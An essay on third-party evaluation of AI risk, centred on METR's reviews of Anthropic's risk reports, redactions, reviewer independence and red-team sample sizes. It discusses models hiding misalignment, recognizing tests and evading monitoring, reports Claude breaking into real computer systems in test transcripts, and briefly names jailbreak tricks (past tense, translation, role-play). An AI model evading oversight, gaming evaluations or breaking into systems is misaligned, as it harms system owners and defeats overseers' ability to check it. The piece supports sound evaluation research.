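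Four arguments support the "very unlikely" in the middle row, each with its own rating. Anthropic's experience with earlier models makes unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Experiments in which Anthropic trained models to misbehave make it "somewhat unlikely", partly because the misbehavior was easy to see. The training that produced the current models also makes it "somewhat unlikely", and the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic tests and audits a model for bad behavior, makes it "unlikely".

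Four arguments for the same conclusion are stronger than one only to the extent that they can fail separately. Anthropic's experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the company would have noticed severe misalignment in them, and the alignment assessment relies on the same assumption about current models. Both arguments depend on the section's first claim, that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence.

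Suppose each of these two arguments would miss severe misalignment one time in five. If they fail independently, both miss it one time in 25. But if both fail because the model is good at hiding its misalignment, both miss it one time in five, so the second argument adds nothing.

The first limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Another is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this offers little reassurance to a reader who worries that Claude is hiding something.

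### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic words these claims without percentages, so a reader has to supply them. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%. For that reader, the chance that pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic fails to contain it is 1% × 30% = 0.3%. Another might take the same phrases to mean 10% and 55%, which gives 10% × 45% = 4.5%, or 15 times as much. The regulator in the earlier release example wanted to delay any model with more than a 0.6% chance of an incident. If every uncontained case led to an incident, the regulator would release the model at 0.3% and delay it at 4.5%.

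Describing risk in words also makes inconsistency hard to detect. An evaluator whose private estimate rises from 1% to 3% can keep writing "very low" without saying anything false. Anthropic avoided this in its report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, by calling the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so readers could see that its judgment had changed while the rating stayed the same.

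Anthropic's rating moved from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that most press coverage led with this change. The two ratings don't concern quite the same thing. The August report covers more capable models, and its section "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" was called "Sabotage" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February. Anthropic also noted in August that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". That admission is useful because readers learn from it that the case was close to the border between the two ratings, though not where that border is.

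Even METR has used "low" and "very low" loosely. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees in its summary that the risk is "low", and eight pages later that the risk from Opus 4's use inside the company is "very low". Nothing suggests METR meant different levels of risk, although a change from one phrase to the other was news a year later.

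Even rough numbers would help here. An evaluator who writes "between 0.5% and 3%" can still be wrong, but readers can tell when the estimate changes and compare it with their own thresholds.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the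 public evidence suggested.

A model can be harmless because it is well aligned or because it isn't able to do much damage. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low would get most of this wrong.

Two companies could each face a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from misalignment. At Company A, there is a 50% chance that the model is severely misaligned, but only a 0.2% chance that a misaligned model of its ability would cause a catastrophe. At Company B, there is a 0.2% chance that the model is misaligned and a 50% chance that a misaligned one would cause a catastrophe. Both can truthfully publish the same rating. If each company then trains a more capable model, and the chance that a misaligned one would cause a catastrophe rises to 60% at both, the total risk rises to 30% at Company A but only to 0.12% at Company B.

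METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's rating for July 2026, but it is very weak evidence that Claude is aligned. The rating could also quickly become outdated as models improve.

A correct rating also doesn't show that the method behind it is good. A smoke alarm with a dead battery is right every night there is no fire. Anthropic's method deserves credit only if it would give a different rating when the risk was high, and Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that it would. METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt in March, when it reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might recognize tests.

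One conclusion in Anthropic's February report was probably right, but the published evidence didn't establish it. The report claimed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

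Limited capability mattered in the 2025 review too. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that would not be obvious in the evaluations. It considered this unlikely and accepted the rating, citing experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks of more than tens of minutes, so an argument that depends on the model being weak was easier to accept for it than it will be for its successors.

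### Who decides what readers see

A company that lets a reviewer read its private documents usually keeps some control over what the reviewer publishes. The terms and the amount made public differ between METR's reviews.

The 2025 review was fairly open. Anthropic (2025) redacted passages from its pilot report that could help people misuse its models, or that were commercially sensitive and had too little public benefit to justify release. It showed METR all the redactions and asked for comments. METR judged them small and, on balance, justified. METR also asked Anthropic to summarize some redacted information about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, and Anthropic added details to the public version. However, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its "assurance checklist", a set of questions about assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on.

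METR also had access to non-public material for its reviews in early 2026. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report on automated research, drew on non-public evidence, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

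METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve non-public evidence for release, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

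The heaviest redactions were in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster the company is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The table compares this assessment with the October review and the 2025 review.

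| METR's publication | What METR could examine | What happened before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal review of it, interviews with staff | METR could not publish the checklist answers |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review and did neither |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data, interviews and a private risk report | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

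Anthropic could have suppressed the October review, but it made no redactions. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed only minor points and none of its conclusions. In November, METR could share its main conclusions freely but not most of the evidence for them. One likely reason for the difference is that the November team had spent eleven weeks with the company's data, and so knew much more confidential information than a reviewer who had read only the company's report. Anthropic said that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

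A veto can matter even if a company never seems to use it. The public can read only the reviews that companies allowed to be published, so the absence of vetoes among them doesn't show that vetoes are rare. A reviewer might also soften a draft beforehand to avoid a veto. METR's statement that it changed no conclusions covers what happened after Anthropic saw the draft.

Readers are better off when a reviewer may at least disclose that material was redacted. In November, METR was allowed to do this, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A second opinion would help most with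 evidence like this, but outside scientists can't give one because they can't see the evidence.

Both companies have since announced more permanent arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter a lot if a model is about to go on sale.

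### Whether reviewers make reports more candid

An early version of METR's 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones in Anthropic's draft. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, and METR says the published report addressed many of its earlier points. Anthropic clearly changed its report in response, though the drop doesn't show exactly how many issues it fixed, because some of the remaining ones were new.

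Outside review can also improve what a company knows, even before the reviewers find anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic's earlier count seems to have been sincere but wrong, so the correction improved quality more than consistency.

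Anthropic also sometimes volunteers damaging facts. In the August report, it disclosed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons had not run on a large body of contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz, in his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing much that it didn't have to. Damaging admissions are good evidence of candor about the facts admitted, but weaker evidence about the overall rating. Nobody can tell how many of them Anthropic would have made if it hadn't expected outsiders to read the report.

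Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't withdraw. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges replies that a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Under the standards for accountants, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to decline the work.

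People also move between the two organizations. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he was moving from Anthropic to METR. This is the kind of tie Gyges means, but Benton left because he thinks AI companies are imposing an unprecedented level of risk on society. Someone who has worked on Anthropic's safety team will also know what to ask for. A rule excluding everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people able to judge the evidence.

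METR's defenders can argue that it was independent in other respects. It took no payment for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. METR itself disclosed its social ties. It also called a client's report "far from adequate", which a reviewer anxious to please would be unlikely to write.

METR criticized Anthropic's arguments but accepted its overall rating of the risk in October 2025 and again in May, October and November 2026. These agreements don't show whether METR is independent, because an independent reviewer would have accepted the rating if the risk really was low, and a reviewer under Anthropic's influence would have accepted it regardless. METR's criticisms are better evidence of independence, though not proof, since a company might tolerate sharp criticism as long as the verdict stays favorable. After the 2025 review,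 METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would then depend less on the reviewers' independence. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could make the difficult judgments themselves, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly reviewers. Cotra thinks companies' current safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Words like "low" have the same problem. Even METR's report on the incident fell somewhat short of her ideal, since it left out the prompts and code the investigators had used.

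Cotra published the essay in September 2026. The November assessment shows how hard her standard is to meet. METR could tell readers its conclusions, but they could not check most of the reasoning, so on the central question they had to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That still has some value, because METR doesn't profit when Anthropic sells a model.

### When public and private wording differ

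The most direct evidence about consistency comes from a different part of the August report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said that the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of 2 was also a threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy.

METR had read the private version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up factor just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

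The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't a lie, but it left out the uncertainty, as the Weather Service's flood forecast for Grand Forks did. Nobody could have found the omission from the public report alone, because "not yet by a factor of 2" doesn't show that the estimate was so close to two.

The private version is a record of Anthropic's own judgment before the dispute. It doesn't directly show what Anthropic's staff believed, because the company wrote it knowing that METR would read it, and the people who worked on it may have disagreed with one another.

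A reviewer with both versions can establish that they differ, but needs separate evidence about the speed-up to tell which is closer to the truth. Here that evidence is weak. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible, but not certain, that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about 2 times the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. If the speed-up in July was 1.3, Anthropic's public statement was accurate and the doubt it left out was unnecessary, but if it was 3, both versions were too low.

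## Evidence that evaluations change decisions

An evaluation has value if it leads somebody to make a different decision, and that decision turns out better than the one they would have made without it. We could compare the two outcomes for Finley's hypothetical railroads because the cost-loss model gave each railroad's expenses with and without his forecasts. But a company releases a model only once, so nobody sees what the company would have done if it had skipped the tests.

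A good outcome doesn't show that the information behind a decision was good. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, points out that an AI agent can forecast accurately and still decide badly, or do well despite poorly calibrated beliefs. In a case study of an agent that manages investments, Dixon removed some of the agent's components and found that its estimates of the state of the market improved its decisions. Nobody can rerun a company's release decision without the evaluation, so the evidence about real decisions is weaker. The table lists four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

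| Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| The company had the result when it decided | Whether anyone took it into account |
| The company gave the result as a reason | Whether it would have done the same anyway |
| The company decided differently when results differed | Whether something else had changed too |
| Somebody compared outcomes with and without the result | How much of the difference was luck |

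### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. These safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), are meant to stop people from using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and from stealing the model itself.

Anthropic said in its announcement that its policy requires ASL-3 for any model that reaches a set level of dangerous capability, or that the company has not yet determined to be far enough below that level. Anthropic couldn't rule out the capability from its tests of Opus 4. It called its use of ASL-3 a "precautionary and provisional action", in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

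Because of this decision, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate models that read conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. It also used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model, so a thief would need longer to copy such a large file and would be easier to catch.

Anthropic had made the opposite decision about its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It tested that model, determined that ASL-3 wasn't necessary, and released the model with the baseline safeguards. The same company, following the same kind of rule, chose different safeguards when its test results differed. This is better evidence that evaluations change decisions than a company's assurance that it takes tests seriously.

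However, Anthropic's preparations had also advanced between the two releases. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to start putting ASL-3 safeguards in place even though 3.7 Sonnet didn't need them, because it expected that near-future models might. It may have launched Opus 4 with the new safeguards simply because they were ready.

If Anthropic had followed its policy without testing Opus 4, it would have used ASL-3, because without tests it could hardly have determined that the model was far enough below the limit. The inconclusive tests therefore led to the same safeguards as no tests would have. By this comparison, the tests that changed a decision were those of 3.7 Sonnet, which allowed Anthropic to use lighter safeguards. But a company with no testing program might never have adopted such a policy. Anthropic had released every earlier model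 with the baseline safeguards, and without any tests it might have done the same with Opus 4.

It is harder to tell whether the decision led to a better result. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic's tests before release suggested that they would make it much harder to get around the model's restrictions, but attacks with such weapons are so rare that a year without one would be likely with or without the classifiers.

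The filters against biological weapons also had a gap, mentioned in the previous section. From the month Opus 4 came out, they did not run on contractors' conversations, which The Next Web puts at 133 million exchanges. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security professionals, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the gap. The gap doesn't show that anyone was harmed, but even a good decision to add filters has no value for conversations they don't cover.

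### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains two ways the company can meet it. It may have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it may "observe or expect" its models to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

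Anthropic has a test that bears on whether models could replace its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic's researchers succeeded on 85% of the tasks, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026). These results support Anthropic's view that its models had not yet replaced its researchers.

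Other tests had become much less useful. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its "low" rating for automated research than in earlier reports. It was seeing early signs of acceleration, and its most specific tests were saturated, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models. A saturated test can't help with a decision that depends on how far a model is above the test's ceiling.

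The company therefore had to judge the pace of progress from trends. In its public report, it put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

METR's later estimate for October was just as uncertain. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. The threshold of 2 is well inside both ranges, so the measurements couldn't show whether it had been crossed.

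When measurements are this uncertain, the decision depends on the burden of proof. Under the rule for Opus 4, Anthropic had to use stricter safeguards unless it could place the model well below the limit. Under the rule for automated research, the threshold is triggered only if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. If the earlier burden of proof had applied in August 2026, the same central estimate of just below 2 would probably have triggered the threshold.

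Anthropic changed its public position while preparing to sell shares. In its prospectus of October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerned a single model, while the announcement concerned the company's future progress.

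Four days before the announcement, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, relied on the assessment's findings that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Her argument depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If that earlier progress had been 20% faster than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be a speed-up of only 1.67 times under the policy. Brinsa reports that a relatively slow period before late 2025 may have made the later increase look larger than it was.

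METR published its assessment five days before Anthropic's announcement, but the timing doesn't show that the assessment caused the announcement. Anthropic had already said on November 2 that it might soon meet the threshold. It may have known METR's conclusions by then, since it had the right to redact them before publication. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That suggests the company might have reached the same decision without METR, although McCandlish's view may have developed during the eleven weeks of METR's investigation.

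It is reasonable to let expectations count, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has accelerated, the research behind it is already done, and a company that waits for the scores may act too late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation, because Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Anthropic plans to respond to crossing the threshold by recording critical AI development work, using AI to search those records for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models, and assessing alignment more thoroughly. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those on its own. On November 10 it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. The clearest result so far is a disclosure to investors, and it is too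 early to say whether the company will develop its models differently.

Mowshowitz doubts that formal thresholds have much effect on companies' decisions. He expects a company to change or ignore a threshold if the model that crossed it seems harmless, and to be cautious with an obviously risky model even if it hasn't crossed one. If he is right, companies act on their overall judgment of the danger, and a test has value only if it changes that judgment.

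### Models that companies held back or released anyway

When Claude Mythos became publicly known in April 2026, Anthropic said it didn't plan to release it to the public. 新智元 recounts that the company then started Project Glasswing and later released a related model, Fable 5. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2. Neither decision can be credited to a particular test. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be too specialized for general use or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may fear helping its competitors. Only the danger would be a reason to credit a safety evaluation with the decision.

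Evidence more clearly changed a decision when OpenAI paused access to a long-running model. But the evidence came from limited internal use, so the pause suggests that a cautious trial is valuable and counts against the earlier tests.

Companies have released other models despite poor results. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 despite its lower honesty rate on MASK, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite forecasting an increase in disallowed sexual content. The forecast rate for Sol was low, though, and a developer may reasonably think a better model is worth a small increase in one kind of failure. The results may also have influenced later training. But readers could more easily judge whether a test affected a release if companies announced beforehand which scores would prevent one.

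Criticism of an evaluation can also change a report without changing the decision the report supports. METR criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February report on automated research, then published a second version of its review to cover the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. Those revisions may have left readers better informed, but Opus 4.6 was already available and METR accepted the report's conclusion, so the review gave Anthropic little reason to withdraw the model.

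### Accuracy and profit in forecasting benchmarks

AI forecasting allows a more direct comparison between quality and value, because researchers can simulate a decision and calculate what it would have earned. *Automated Oracle*, by accelxr, describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models forecast events that people bet on at the American exchange Kalshi. Every model receives the same news and market prices. The benchmark computes each model's Brier score and the average return from using its forecasts to bet against the market.

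The models' Brier scores do not correlate reliably with their returns, and their ranking depends on the measure used. Some models with mediocre accuracy earned strong returns from sports upsets.

A model can be less accurate than the market and still lead to profitable bets. Suppose the market gives each of ten teams a 10% chance of winning its game, so a ticket that pays $1 if the team wins costs 10 cents. Two of the ten teams win. A model that copied the market's 10% gets a Brier score of 0.17, and a model that forecast 40% for every team gets a worse score of 0.20. But a bettor using the first model has no reason to buy tickets, while a bettor using the second buys all ten for $1 and collects $2. The second model's forecasts were further from the truth than the market's, but they correctly implied that the tickets were underpriced.

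The simulated return is closer to Murphy's idea of value than the Brier score is, because it involves a decision and compares the result with not betting. However, it measures value only to a bettor, and a few lucky upsets could dominate a short record. Large bets would also change real market prices.

A forecast can add useful information even if it is less accurate than what a user already has. accelxr cites a test on 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets. The markets had a Brier score of 0.111 (lower is better) and the AI system AIA Forecaster had 0.126, but a combination of the two scored 0.106. Someone who could consult only one should have chosen the markets, but the AI's forecasts contained information that market prices did not reflect.

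An accurate forecast can also add nothing. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the managers of ForecastBench, another forecasting benchmark, who found that when they included market forecasts in the prompts, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts, and 26 of its 122 answers were exact copies. A model that copies a good market gets a good score, but its forecasts are of no use to anyone who can look up the market price.

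Good Judgment sells forecasts by people with exceptional records, whom it calls Superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI can't replace them. It mainly complains that ForecastBench differs from the work its clients pay for. Half of the overall score comes from questions about standard data series, such as interest rates and temperatures, where AI has plenty of past data. All the questions have yes-or-no answers, while clients often need probabilities for several outcomes, or help deciding what to ask.

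The choice of questions affects whether people or AI models appear to forecast better. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median Superforecaster on a preliminary leaderboard that used only data series. By mid-April only one did. On questions from forecasting websites, which are closer to clients' concerns, the Superforecasters did better, with a Brier score of about 0.039 compared with about 0.059 for the best AI. Stronger models have come out since then. The comparison was also indirect, because the people answered their questions in 2024 and the models answered different ones later, with an adjustment for difficulty.

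Good Judgment makes a reasonable case that the benchmark omits things its clients need, but it gives no example of its forecasts improving a client's decision. Its Superforecasters' lead on the benchmark is evidence of quality. Showing their value to a client would require evidence of better decisions, as it would for an AI.

### Whether value must mean a changed decision

METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Someone who shares that aim could object that looking for changed decisions is too narrow. Voters and legislators can't respond to a danger they don't know about, and their response may come years after a report. Knowledge from an evaluation can also be useful for decisions that nobody foresaw at the time. And if a company behaves better because it expects outsiders to examine it, an evaluation may prevent a reckless decision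 even if it finds nothing wrong.

METR's November assessment reached people outside the company. AP (2026) reported on the day of publication that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had led many people to expect faster progress. He noted that one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly because he had already expected rapid acceleration.

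These are real changes in what people believe, and the objection is right that an evaluation can be valuable long before anyone acts on it. But showing that benefit still requires identifying who would use the evaluation and comparing their decisions with those they would have made without it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. If it does, one could ask whether it would have done so without METR's public findings. Investors are another possible user, since they have to decide whether to buy Anthropic's shares and at what price. METR accepts part of this standard, since METR (2025) names company risk management and government risk tracking as the intended uses of its work.

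Even the benefits of accountability can leave evidence. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in by Claude that its own earlier search had missed. Anthropic was the user of the evaluation in this case, and the earlier search was the comparison. A researcher could look for similar effects by comparing what companies check and disclose before and after they give outsiders access.

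Deciding which evaluations to pay for also requires naming a user. Dixon includes a proof that extra information can't make an ideal decision-maker worse off, and concludes that the practical question is whether the information is worth the resources needed to get it. The METR staff who worked on the November assessment could have spent those eleven weeks examining another company, or testing whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch a misaligned model.

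## Checking claims about rare or catastrophic failures

Bickel and colleagues could compare nearly 13 million rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Even Finley, who forecast a rare event, could check his forecasts against 51 tornadoes in one spring. Nobody has a record like that for the AI failures people fear most, such as a model that helps somebody start an epidemic or sabotages its developer's safety research. The main objection to treating AI evaluations as forecasts is that nobody can measure how well evaluators predict an event that has never happened.

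The objection is largely right about a catastrophe that could happen only once. But many serious failures are rare only as a share of conversations, and a popular model may have billions of conversations. Evaluators can estimate how often such failures will occur, although every method depends on assumptions that evaluators can't fully check.

### What a million clean conversations can show

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and a failure in one conversation doesn't affect the chance of a failure in another. The chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

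p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in 1 million conversations, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about three per million. If the rate were any higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

The true rate could be far below that limit and still matter. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million has a 9.5% chance of including it. If users then had 1 billion conversations, about 100 would include the failure. Evaluators would need about 30 million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

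### What red-team tests establish

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behavior. Kaur argues that a test has to meet three conditions before anyone can draw conclusions from it about deployment:

- It has enough prompts to detect the difference that matters.
- Its prompts represent what the model will face in use.
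- Good behavior on its prompts carries over to other prompts, so that the model has learned to avoid the harm and not just to refuse certain wordings.

Kaur audited eight published sets of tests, each with 250 to 2,100 prompts. The table shows how likely a model is to complete a test without giving a harmful answer, assuming the prompts are independent.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
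|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. That is plenty to expose a model that fails one time in 100, but a model that fails one time in 10,000 would nearly always pass every prompt. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to pass them all as one that fails 1% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence for the lower rate. When the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to pass them all.

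Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more prompts. Evaluators need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If they use AdvBench, they have a 23% chance of detecting the same drop.

The effective number of prompts is often smaller than the actual number, because test designers write many prompts as variations on a few templates. If a test has 25 prompts per template and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur also describes a report on Anthropic's Claude 2 in which the model gave a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts. The evaluators had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Readers therefore can't calculate the share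 of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts.

Kaur found that prompts from AdvBench and a similar test, HarmBench, resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user messages. Those messages came from ordinary chats, so this doesn't show that the test prompts are unlike real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Refusals of test prompts also may not carry over to other prompts, since people have repeatedly got around models' refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or presenting it as role-play.

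A skilled attack can provide much more evidence than a prompt from a list. Suppose an expert's attack would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. The attack is then nine times as likely to fail against the acceptable model as against the dangerous one. A failed attack therefore provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers would if the dangerous model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable model on one in 2,000. But if the attack would also succeed 85% of the time against the acceptable model, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail there. To weigh a failed attack, evaluators therefore need to try the same attack on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the attack works on them.

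Extra tests also add little evidence if the model recognizes them and has a policy of behaving well whenever it does, because all the results then depend on that one policy.

Kaur assumed the failure rates in these calculations, so the audit shows what the tests could detect, not how dangerous any model is. If the more dangerous of two models fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts and the safer one fails half as often, a test limited to 100,000 prompts that finds no failures will less than double the odds that the tested model is the safer one. For failures this rare, Kaur recommends that developers name the other evidence they rely on instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

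### Testing risky cases more often

Evaluators who know which cases are risky can test them much more often than they occur in use, then correct for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each tested case gets a weight, P/Q, where P is its probability in use and Q is its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of cases tested.

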